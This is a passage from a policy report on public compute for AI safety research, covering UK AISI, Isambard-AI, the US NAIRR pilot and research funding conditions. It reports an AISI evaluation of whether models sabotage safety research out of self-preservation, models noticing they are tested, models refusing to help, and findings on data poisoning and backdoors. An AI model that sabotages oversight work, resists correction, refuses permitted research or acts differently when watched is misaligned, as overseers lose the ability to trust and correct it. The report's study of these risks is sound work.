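Anderljung and colleagues saw that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested paying companies, promising good security for their models, and relying on their wish to have outsiders confirm their safety claims. The resource would have more influence over models trained on its own chips, because developers who used those chips could be expected to put their models on the platform.

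AISI's own tests illustrate the limits of an ordinary API. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model played the user and simulated the computer system's responses. Some tasks were meant to make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself, so a model that cared about its own survival would have a reason to do them badly.

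The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or three versions of Claude, although two of the Claude models often openly refused to help. They warn that their scenarios covered a limited set of tasks, and that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

The study doesn't mention Isambard-AI or say how much compute it used. It depended on access that only the companies could grant. Anthropic provided a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the full text of its models' reasoning. When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its score of zero may show only that they had less to read. More compute from Isambard-AI wouldn't have resolved that uncertainty.

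Different research questions therefore need different kinds of access.

| Research question | Access needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are a model's answers biased? | Prompts and answers through an API | Anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 |
| Does a model suspect that someone is testing it? | The full text of its reasoning | Sabotage tests of Claude and GPT-5 |
| Can a new token keep bad habits contained? | The model's weights, and chips to retrain it | The "quarantine" experiment |
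| How does training data shape behaviour? | Enough chips to train models from scratch | Poisoned documents; stories about AI |

Some of these gaps are easier to close than they look. Anderljung and colleagues point out that an API can let researchers fine-tune a model, and that a developer could let outsiders analyse its inner workings remotely without giving away the weights. But no API lets a researcher change the data a model was originally trained on, so a safety program also needs its own chips.

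National programs have adopted only parts of the proposal. The US pilot helps researchers use companies' finished models as well as public machines. AISI, a government body, has early access to leading models, but that access doesn't extend to universities. The University of Bristol is preparing a service that will run AI models on Isambard-AI for a wide range of users, which is the closest Britain has come to a public platform. Bristol presents it as a way to meet demand for fast, cheap answers from AI models. The service could become a safety tool if Bristol let approved researchers see more of a model's workings than ordinary users can, but it would still need companies' permission to host their closed models.

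### Safety research that also makes models better

Reserved compute could backfire if the research it supports makes AI more capable as well as safer. For example, an Alignment Project grant funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models away from dangerous behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A company could adopt the faster training without using the parts of the research that could improve safety.

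The quarantine experiment raises the same issue. If the method worked well, developers could train on data they now throw away because it teaches bad habits, and their models might gain skills from it.

Tice and colleagues' method had the opposite effect, lowering average scores on seven standard tests by two to four percentage points. They call a loss like this a "safety tax" and argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when the tax is low. This argument answers the objection well, at least where no law requires the technique. A safety method that makes a model slightly worse may go unused, and a small gain in capability may be what gets a method adopted in models with millions of users.

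The reply is weaker when the capability benefit is large and easy to separate from the safety benefit. Small public projects can affect the frontier even if their models are far behind it, as Tice and colleagues' were, because a company can read the paper and apply the idea to its own models.

A funder can therefore do most to limit this risk when it selects projects. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't cover how far a proposal would also speed up AI development, though a reviewer could raise the point. Gan's simulations suggested that a regulator loses more by not knowing the size of this effect than by misjudging how productive safety research is. The funder could ask applicants what a company would gain by using only the part of their work that improves performance. Their answers would be guesses, but reviewers could at least compare two projects with similar safety value and choose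 the one less useful to a company that puts speed first.

Publishing research on attacks carries a different risk, because it informs attackers as well as defenders. Both now know that 250 documents may be enough to poison a model. That finding helps developers, who had wrongly relied on the size of their datasets for protection. The case for publishing is weaker when attackers can use a result immediately and defenders have no fix, as with cheap retraining of a model that anyone can download.

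### Work that might have happened anyway

A reserved share could also go to research that someone else would have funded. The displaced users would then have given up their compute time for nothing. For its Challenge Fund, a smaller program, AISI asks for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to its *Grants* page. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain why their organisation needed the money, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). These questions may discourage a wealthy company from applying. But applicants know which answer the funder wants, and many don't know what they would do if rejected.

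The studies on Isambard-AI differ in how much they seem to have needed it. Anthropic took part in the poisoning research and could have supplied all the chips, since 175,000 GPU hours would cost about $480,000 to rent, a trivial amount for a company of its size. AISI's involvement may still have mattered, for example by making the results more credible or by persuading Anthropic that the project was worth its staff's time.

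The case is much stronger for Geodesic Research. Tice and colleagues wrote that their work "was only made possible" by donated computing from Bristol and two other supporters. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the cost of the study supports this one. Three of its four models were trained from scratch. Each took 20,000 H100 hours, so renting the GPUs for all three would have cost about $164,000, before any failed runs or further experiments. A charity might eventually have paid that. Even with the donations, the team lacked the computing to repeat its training runs and see how much the results varied by chance, so more GPU hours would have produced better evidence.

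A nonprofit with no chips of its own can't respond to a grant of public compute by moving its own chips from safety research to other work. Reserved compute is therefore likely to add the most to safety research when it goes to such groups. A funder could let companies take part as partners but ask them to bring their own chips.

Money is harder to trace than chips. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the original fund as a meaningful addition to a field that had relied heavily on philanthropy. But part of the £27 million came from companies and foundations that already paid for safety research. If OpenAI would otherwise have given its £5.6 million to other outside researchers, the Alignment Project changed who chose the recipients without increasing total funding. Having AISI choose could still be an improvement, since it doesn't sell AI models.

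AISI has the records to measure much of this. It shortlisted 101 teams, helped them improve their proposals and then rejected 41. It could ask those 41 what happened next. If 30 had found other money and done the work within a year, the grants were mostly replacing other funding. If only five had, the grants probably made much of the research possible. The rejected proposals were presumably weaker on average, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that narrowly won and teams that narrowly lost. AISI would also need to check whether rejected teams that found funding elsewhere had displaced other safety projects. UKRI could also ask applicants who lose its compute lottery what happened next.

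## How the safety aims of the US research resource have changed

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free access to computing, data and AI models. Its pilot opened in January 2024 with a call for projects on safe AI. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, announced a new centre to run the resource and didn't mention safety. Part of this shift had already happened by May 2024, well before the change of president.

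### The ethics review in the 2023 plan

In 2020 Congress ordered a plan for the resource, and 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations spent 18 months writing it. The resulting plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), set four goals for the resource: innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and "trustworthy AI".

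The task force wanted an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members to help the resource's operator write criteria for judging research proposals. Senior federal officials would review the criteria, and the operator would publish them. Ethics would then have affected who got compute, though the task force left open whether reviewers would score proposals on ethics or reject them on ethical grounds. Every user would also have to complete training before getting access and repeat it each year.

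The review and the training both dealt mostly with responsible research conduct. The NAIRR Task Force framed the review around privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the training covered the same subjects. A dangerous biology model that used no personal data could have passed the review. The board was also supposed to advise on "AI risks and blind spots", so a determined board might have looked beyond those subjects.

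The task force pointed the operator to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The framework deals with model safety more directly, but the operator only had to "consider" it. The plan also drew on the Five Safes, which are principles for handling sensitive data rather than for model safety. For example, "safe outputs" means results that don't reveal anyone's private information.

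Reviewers would have examined the largest requests most closely. Staff would have handled small ones, worth about $1,000 of computing, in under two weeks. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, $1,000 rents about 365 GPU hours, more than the 290 hours it took to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A team could therefore have altered a powerful open-weight model without an expert panel seeing its proposal.

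NSF doesn't appear to have set up the board or the review. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals listed six criteria, none of them on ethics. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which sought an organisation to run the resource, described managing the pilot through "light-weight governance structures". It required the new operator to set up a user forum, but not an ethics board. NSF said only that it might form its own advisory board. University ethics committees still check research on human subjects, regardless of who owns the chips.

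Lack of money is one likely reason for the change. The task force budgeted $2.6 billion over six years, including $55–65 million a year for the operator. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts NSF's award for the operations centre at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. Other teams still do some of the operator's work, but that budget leaves little money to hire reviewers who understand dangerous models.

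### From the main theme to one topic in thirteen

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the research resource. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) announced the pilot in January 2024, with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. NSF said the pilot would at first support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", as well as some uses of AI in healthcare and sustainability. The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" come from the order's title.

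The first call stayed open until 1 March 2024, according to Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*. It named five research aims:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- defending models against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them fail
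- ensuring that a model "obeys safety guarantees"

Reviewers scored proposals on six criteria, the first of which was fit with this theme. Safety was therefore both a priority area and a scored criterion, the strongest position it has held in any of the resource's calls. But this criterion assessed a project's topic, and a project on a safety topic can still be risky. A proposal for an automatic way to break models' safeguards, for example, would have fitted the theme very well. The NAIRR Pilot also required all results to be "open and publishable" and, like Bristol's contract, made no exception for dangerous findings.

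On 6 May 2024 the pilot opened a broader call. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists the call's 13 focus areas. One was "societally-relevant research on AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", alongside cancer treatment, farming and advanced manufacturing. Two others touched on responsible use and privacy. Safety was still a priority area, but the pilot no longer stated a preference for it over the other areas.

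The program opened to research beyond AI safety under Biden, less than four months after the first call. On the day it launched the pilot, NSF had already promised a second, broader call. A program that serves all of American science has good reasons to open up quickly, since most of its users don't study AI safety and Congress is unlikely to pay billions for a resource that excludes them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the list of topics seems to have stayed in place. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists the same 13 areas beside a link to an April 2025 webinar. The safety topic could survive without anyone defending it, because removing one line from a long list would have taken more effort than leaving it in.

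### What the projects studied

The first call led to 35 awards. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives seven examples of their topics.

| Type of work | Topics in the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| Model safety | Safety and security of language models |
| Privacy | Models trained across separate datasets; artificial data that protects real people |
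| Science and its data | Permafrost damage; aquatic science; crop pests; security of medical images |

Press officers choose examples for variety, so these seven projects may not represent all 35. Still, they show that the pilot applied its theme loosely. It had said it might "secondarily" consider other projects, and it evidently did, since one of the seven maps permafrost from satellite images, which does not make AI safer.

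By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, about 4% of them from the round with the safety theme. Some later projects also concern model safety. A March 2026 copy of the pilot's home page, stored in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, features projects on security flaws in models that write code and on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that data poisoning can plant.

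The pilot publishes every project's title and abstract, so outsiders could classify all of them. They would have to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as a featured project on making decentralised training more resilient. They would also need each project's GPU hours, because ten small safety projects can use less compute than one large climate model.

Researchers also need money to use free compute. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the pilot doesn't fund the research itself and that applicants should already have funding. Cancelling grants therefore gives a government another way to end a line of research. From April 2025, NSF cancelled many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that some of them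 concerned deepfake detection, which the Energy Department had listed first among the planned uses of the pilot's computers a year earlier. A team that lost such a grant could have kept its GPU hours but had nobody to run the experiments.

### Four goals and the numbers that measure them

NSF published its call for an operator in September 2025. The last of the four goals it set for the resource was to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". Interpretability means working out how a model arrives at its answers. The other three goals were faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, and more use of public and private resources.

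The diversity goal from the 2023 plan was gone, and the safety goal had new wording. The new wording is more specific in one way, because it names interpretability, an identifiable field of research that could help people detect deception in models. "Trust" is vaguer. An undated NSF brochure words the goal as "Advance public trust in AI", which a government could achieve through good publicity without making the models any safer.

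NSF's suggested measures of success included the numbers of users and students, geographic reach, patents, startups, jobs, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the resource. None of the suggestions measures safety. The last would count a paper on interpretability the same as a paper on training models faster. The six additional criteria for choosing the operator covered its strategy, leadership, staffing, plan, budget and milestones.

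At this stage safety was a goal of the program, which is weaker than a priority area because it doesn't by itself affect any application. But NSF requires the operator to tie its metrics to all four goals, so the operator will have to count something under "interpretability, security, and trust". It could count vulnerabilities that researchers reported and developers then fixed, models that teams tested for dangerous abilities before release, or people who attended a webinar on trustworthy AI.

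The choice matters because NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and base later support on the outcome. A manager who expects NSF to ask about startups and patents will give time to projects that produce them.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award, with a partner centre in Texas. In its September 2026 announcement, NSF emphasised expanding access, scientific discovery and "American leadership in science and technology". The San Diego centre's announcement had the same emphasis, but a background note at the end listed the four goals, with "interpretability, security and trust" unchanged. That goal is therefore still official, although neither organisation promoted it. The announcements don't bind NSF, which could still publish a call on interpretability without changing the award.

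### Companies' credits and companies' rules

The task force had said that federal money must be the resource's main support, but companies and other private partners contributed 73% of the pilot's total value, mostly as credits, models and services. Donors may value such gifts at list prices, so the true share could be lower. The pilot had 28 private partners by 2025, and its partners at launch included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

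The first 35 projects all ran on systems supported by NSF or the Energy Department. Companies' resources became available with the second call, so the first round, which focused most on safety, depended least on them.

Donors can choose topics, and so in effect set priorities within a public program. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* describes a 2025 offer from Microsoft of up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, enough for about 1.3 million H100 hours at $2.74 an hour. Microsoft offered the credits for work in three areas, which were drug discovery, new materials and "advancing chip design through trustworthy agentic systems". The last area might include some safety work, but its purpose is to design better chips.

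Donors also set some of the rules. The NAIRR Pilot told applicants that each provider handled privacy and security for its own resource, and that eligibility could differ between resources. Researchers who expected to produce something they could sell had to go directly to a provider that allowed it. Anyone who used a company's model had to follow that company's standard usage policy unless the company agreed otherwise.

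These private rules can be stricter than the public ones on model safety. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the use of their models to develop weapons, and they can close the accounts of users who break the ban. The pilot's first call had no equivalent rule. A researcher who wanted help with a pathogen would have been more likely to face a company's access condition than a government one.

The same policies can obstruct safety research. Companies commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but some safety researchers need to make such attempts. A company can grant an exception, but it decides who may look for faults in its own product. NSF could require companies to make exceptions for approved projects as a condition of becoming partners. The company would still control the model, but it couldn't refuse researchers whose projects NSF had approved.

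Critics of public compute worry that this kind of arrangement makes researchers more dependent on the largest companies. Davies and Vipra's warning about subsidies for private computing applies here too, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud may become a paying customer when the credits run out. ALCF also warned applicants that the pilot might remove some donated resources as projects used them up.

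Without the donations, though, the pilot's federal money would have supported far fewer projects. Having more than 25 partners also gives researchers some independence, since a team that wants to criticise one company can ask for another company's credits or for time on a public machine. This independence is weakest for research on a closed model, because only the model's owner can provide access to it.

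### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has a second program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into one platform for scientific discovery. Genesis is built around national problems and the government's own laboratories, whereas NAIRR was designed to spread access widely.

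The order's rules on access are mainly about research security. They cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of outside users. These rules are much stricter than those of the NAIRR pilot, where applicants submitted a three-page proposal. They would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but the order doesn't require vetted users to test models for dangerous abilities.

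NAIRR and Genesis are now moving closer together. Bruch reports that Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, described the centre as specifically aligned with Genesis because it gives more researchers a path to computing and data. Closer ties could help NAIRR survive, since an administration is more likely to fund a program that serves its own plans. They could also shift allocations towards fusion and new materials, leaving less computing time for interpretability research. Safety researchers could still benefit if those ties led to more secure computing, because studies of dangerous models need a secure environment.

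### The bill to make the resource permanent

No law establishes NAIRR. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF has kept it going under its general powers. The CREATE AI Act would establish the resource in statute.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House in March 2025. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new challenges under the Trump administration. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced a Senate version on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none.

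Since then it has stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the full House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee stage.

The bill as introduced included some safety duties. The operator would have to train new users on the "privacy, ethics, safety, and trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to the text on Congress.wiki. PolicyRisk, a commercial site that tracks legislation, says the resource would also need application-review rules, auditing and oversight that focus on the same four subjects. These requirements would revive much of the ethics review from 2023 and explicitly add safety to it. However, LegiScan's *US HB2385* shows that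 the committee approved an amended substitute, so these duties may have changed.

Even the original text gave the operator a lot of discretion. A 20-minute video could meet the training requirement, and a review "focused on" safety could mean either a serious examination of what a model might do or an extra checkbox on a form.

Congress has been considering stronger safety measures in other bills. One of the 11 bills Saxena counted would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. The Science Committee also voted to have CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, track trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Neither measure depends on who receives public compute.

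### How long a safety aim lasts

How easily a government can drop a safety aim depends largely on where someone has written it down.

| Where the aim appears | What ends it | Example from NAIRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic in a call | A new call | Safety was the main theme for less than four months |
| Executive order | A new president | Biden's order lasted just under 15 months |
| Company's usage policy | A change of policy, or the end of the donation | Rules on donated models |
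| Term in an award | The award expires or the funder cancels it | 6 to 12 months for the pilot's users; up to five years for the operations centre |
| Statute | A vote in Congress, or no money | Safety training in the CREATE AI Act, if it passes |

A contract can end before its term is up, as NSF showed in 2025 when it cancelled awards on a large scale. NSF's support for the operations centre also depends on "NAIRR priorities", which it can change. A condition in a user's award would last a year at most, but that is long enough to train and test most models a university group would build.

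A statute would last longer, since one official couldn't remove it by publishing a new web page. But a law can stay in force and have no effect if it isn't funded, as with California's CalCompute. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the American resource is also subject to appropriations, so Congress would have to vote the money separately.

Writing a rule into law can also preserve a poor one. If Congress had written the 2023 ethics review into law word for word, operators would now be checking proposals for privacy and civil rights problems, with no clear duty to ask about biological weapons or AI agents that break into computers. A better law would require a review of dangerous abilities and let a technical body such as CAISI update the tests. A future administration could then weaken the tests somewhat, but it would need Congress to abolish the review.

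The research results of a safety priority last longest. Teams from the first call were expected to publish their findings, and a published method for detecting backdoors stays available even if a new call has different priorities. A short-lived priority area can therefore do lasting good if it supports work that other people go on using. A safety check on users' own projects, however, protects people only while someone is carrying it out.

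NSF doesn't need to wait for Congress to start screening for dangerous abilities. Within a year of its award, the operations centre must submit a plan for how it will allocate compute and support users. NSF could ask the centre to include screening questions in that plan. The centre's award could run until 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term.

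## Whether funding conditions change how researchers work

Screening questions are useful only if they change what researchers do. The closest direct evidence comes from grants, not compute. Around 2020, Stanford University began withholding money for AI research until researchers had completed a review of the harm their project might do to society.

### How Stanford's review works

In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe the review, which they designed to fill a gap left by American universities' institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A team that trains a model on public data often has no human participants, so many boards decline to review the project.

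Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, usually about a page long, describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and what the team will do about them. The funder, Stanford's AI institute, picks the proposals it wants on merit and sends only those to a faculty panel. At least two panellists read each one, one from a related field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panel then meets to discuss the hardest cases. It either recommends funding or sends questions back, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends rejection. The funder makes the final decision but releases no money until the process is over.

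Researchers must therefore complete the review to get access, but it is not clear that they must carry out the plan. Bernstein and colleagues list formal commitments from researchers as an option they didn't adopt, although they intended to look at each project again with its annual grant report.

### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so nobody lost a grant over ethics that year.

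Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants. Researchers from 23 projects (66%) replied, and the published charts imply that there were 26 respondents. Fifteen of them (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though about eight only if the funder required it. The survey left out the six large projects, which had the most contact with the panel.

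The interviews are more informative, because it is easier to say that a review influenced you than to name what you changed. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six other researchers expected to make changes later, five reported none, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

Some teams also made specific promises. A group building AI tutors, worried about replacing teachers, agreed to design its system to assume that a teacher would always be in the room. A group working on stress sensors promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper. The interviews ended in February 2021, too early to see whether teams kept promises like these.

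### How far the results go

The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured what the researchers did before the review, so some of the 58% who reported an influence might have made the same changes anyway. A few had applied to the program because it included an ethics review. The outcomes are self-reported and come from one wealthy university, and the people who designed the process also did the study, although outsiders carried out the interviews. If each of the 12 projects that did not reply had sent one response, the share reporting an influence could have been anywhere from 39% to 71%.

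The results are weakest on model safety. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 seed proposals into 14 categories, and none was specifically about catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Panellists most often raised harm to particular social groups, in 11 proposals, and raised "dual use", the category nearest to model safety, in eight. A typical dual-use example was surveillance by an authoritarian government. On one project using satellite images, the panel objected that only naming the risk of malicious use did nothing to prevent it, but then approved the project without asking for a reply. A panel like this might not persuade a biology team to test whether its model could help someone develop weapons.

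One result does carry over fairly well to compute. On 26 of the 35 projects, panellists raised an issue the researchers had not mentioned. A form that applicants fill in alone would presumably have missed those issues.

In November 2024, *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years of running the review to argue that the National Science Foundation should promote ethical reflection in its own grantmaking. Those five years are good evidence that a funder can keep such a requirement going without driving researchers away, but we can't tell from them whether the researchers' projects became safer. The argument has had little visible effect on the national AI resource, where the foundation had already left out the ethics review that its task force recommended.

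### Human-subjects rules spread beyond public money

The IRBs themselves are a much older case of conditions on public money. HHS, the US health department, requires any institution doing research on people with its support to sign an assurance that it will follow federal rules, and to renew it every five years. For decades the form had a box that American institutions could tick to apply the rules to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. More than three-quarters ticked it in the 1990s, according to IRB Advisor's *Experts* (2013).

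Ticking the box exposed institutions to investigation by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), even over studies that had no federal funding (Kelly, 2024, *Reporting to OHRP*). By 2013, 37% of institutions had withdrawn completely, and another 32% had kept only the basic rules, without the extra protections for groups such as children and prisoners.

Institutions that took back the legal promise usually kept reviewing research. The University of Southern California told its researchers that protection in privately funded studies had to remain equivalent. The American Association of University Professors says most academic institutions require advance approval whether or not a study has federal money. Review had started as a condition of funding, but it had become a general habit that continued after many institutions withdrew the promise.

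Fear of losing money probably helped. IFP, an American think tank, reports that between 1998 and 2002 the health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for failing to run their reviews properly. That risk gives universities a strong reason to review everything, but also a reason to limit what the regulator can inspect. The withdrawals grew over the following years, though administrators mostly blamed paperwork.

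OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* explains that the March 2026 revision removes the box for extending the rules to other studies. An institution can now extend them only as its own policy, without federal oversight of those studies. If universities keep reviewing privately funded work to the same standard, that will be better evidence of a lasting habit than any from the years when many had promised the federal government they would do so.

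A safety condition on public compute might spread through a university in the same way, because one testing procedure is easier to run than two. It is less likely to spread through a startup, which has no review committee and may never apply for public compute again.

### Dangerous biology and the limits of federal funding

American oversight of dangerous biological research shows the limits of funding conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had guidelines on genetic engineering for nearly 50 years, but they are a condition of its awards, so a company that takes no NIH money has no duty to follow them. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend the rules to disease-causing agents, toxins and prions, but they would still apply only as a condition of award. The comment period set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on 19 October.

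The U.S. government has tightened its funding conditions a great deal since 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, replaced a 2024 policy and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society.

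Institutions that take federal life sciences money must now check all of their life sciences research against this definition. Every year they must also report to the government any privately funded projects that meet or might meet it, though the policy only encourages them to stop such work. The policy also only encourages institutions with no federal money to set up similar oversight, but failing to do so could count against later applications. According to a footnote, stopping all of this research would take a new statute.

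The penalties are severe for anyone who depends on federal money. Agencies can revoke current funding, bar an institution from life sciences funding for up to five years, and treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Each year, a review board may also randomly audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. If a university would lose $50 million a year for five years, even a 1% chance of detection means an expected loss of $2.5 million. In the earlier example, a startup that could lose only its GPU hours had no financial reason to comply unless the chance of detection was at least 26%.

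The policy mostly exempts computational research. It doesn't prohibit building biological models or using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. A team could use public chips to model dangerous virus mutations, and the funding ban would apply only when someone proposed to make the virus. A condition on compute could apply earlier.

It is too early to know whether the policy works. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

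In November 2026 the White House added a rule requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from certified companies, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. The rule takes full effect in October 2027.

In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes the policy's design but points out that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone, though it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market, and bills in both chambers would extend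 screening.

A compute program could borrow this idea by letting users fine-tune only models whose developers had published tests for dangerous abilities. Developers that wanted university users would then have a reason to run the tests. As with DNA, developers that didn't care about those users could ignore the rule.

### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of research rules say that conditions produce forms instead of better conduct. They are right about the burden in some cases. The AAUP describes a substance abuse treatment study that needed nine IRB approvals. The approvals took nearly 18 months and 17% of the research budget, partly because every change one board demanded had to go back to all the others. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (2021) describes how even low-risk work, such as surveys and interviews that federal rules exempt, often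 goes through the same process as other research.

Much of this waste comes from duplication and from reviewing harmless projects. A compute program can avoid both with a single review and a few screening questions.

It is harder to judge whether the forms improve conduct. COGR (2024), an association of research universities, notes that many federal research requirements have never been assessed for effectiveness. Its members would like fewer rules, but the complaint is fair. The lack of assessments also means that critics can't show that the rules fail.

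Stanford's experience supports the critics in one respect. In early versions of the review, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to say what they would do about it. Applicants for public money often have the same incentive to play down harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that funders' criteria focus on public benefit and so give applicants little reason to mention possible harm. The UK compute call does include a question about ethical issues, but the answer is scored, so a candid applicant may worry about losing marks. Stanford's panel starts asking questions only after the funder has chosen the project on merit, so researchers there risk less by being candid.

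A form can also make people think if they expect someone knowledgeable to read it. One Stanford engineer said colleagues spent two hours coming up with bad ways to use their technology because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. Two hours of this work adds little to a project that will use a million GPU hours.

Stanford's IRB office found a good way to cut paperwork and still check on researchers. IRB Advisor reports that it stopped requiring annual renewals for about 1,000 non-medical studies and instead audits researchers at random, asking for their last three signed consent forms. Those forms are better evidence of what a researcher did than a renewal form, which contains only the researcher's own account. For a compute program, the equivalent would be the logs and outputs of a safety test, or the model itself.

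### A trial of safety conditions on compute

A funder could test the paperwork criticism directly. For example, it could take teams that have already won compute and plan to release a model, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would get the program's ordinary terms. The second would also have to write a safety statement. The third would have to run agreed tests for dangerous abilities and hand over the logs before receiving its final GPU hours.

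Every team gets compute, so differences between the groups would come from the funding conditions. Comparing winners and losers in the UK lottery would instead measure the effect of receiving an award.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether teams test before release | Logs and test outputs from all three groups |
| Whether the models are safer | Independent testers examine every model without knowing its group |
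| Whether test results affect decisions | Compare each team's original release plan with what it did |
| Whether the practice spreads | Check each team's next project on private compute a year later |
| What the condition costs | Staff time, GPU hours, delays, and teams that refuse or drop out |

If a team drops out, the funder should still count it in its original group. Otherwise a demanding condition could look effective just because the careless teams had left. The funder should also assign everyone in a laboratory to the same group, since colleagues copy each other's methods.

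Every team would have to consent to independent testing of its model. Knowing that their models would be tested could make the teams on ordinary terms more careful, so the trial might understate the condition's effect. If the testers found a serious danger in any model, they would have to warn the team before release, but they could first record what the team had decided to do on its own.

If 30% of teams would normally test for dangerous abilities and the condition raised this to 60%, the trial would need about 40 teams in each group, or 120 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the condition raised testing only to 45%, the trial would need about 160 teams in each group, and more if many came from the same laboratories. Many of the roughly 900 projects on the UK's system will never release a model, so the larger trial would probably need to include teams from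 several countries.

Catastrophes are too rare to use as an outcome in a trial of this size, so the independent tests would be the most important measure. If the teams that wrote safety statements produced impressive documents but their models did no better in those tests than models from teams on ordinary terms, the critics would be right about statements. The funder could then drop the statement and spend the money on testers.

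## Safety rules in openly released public models

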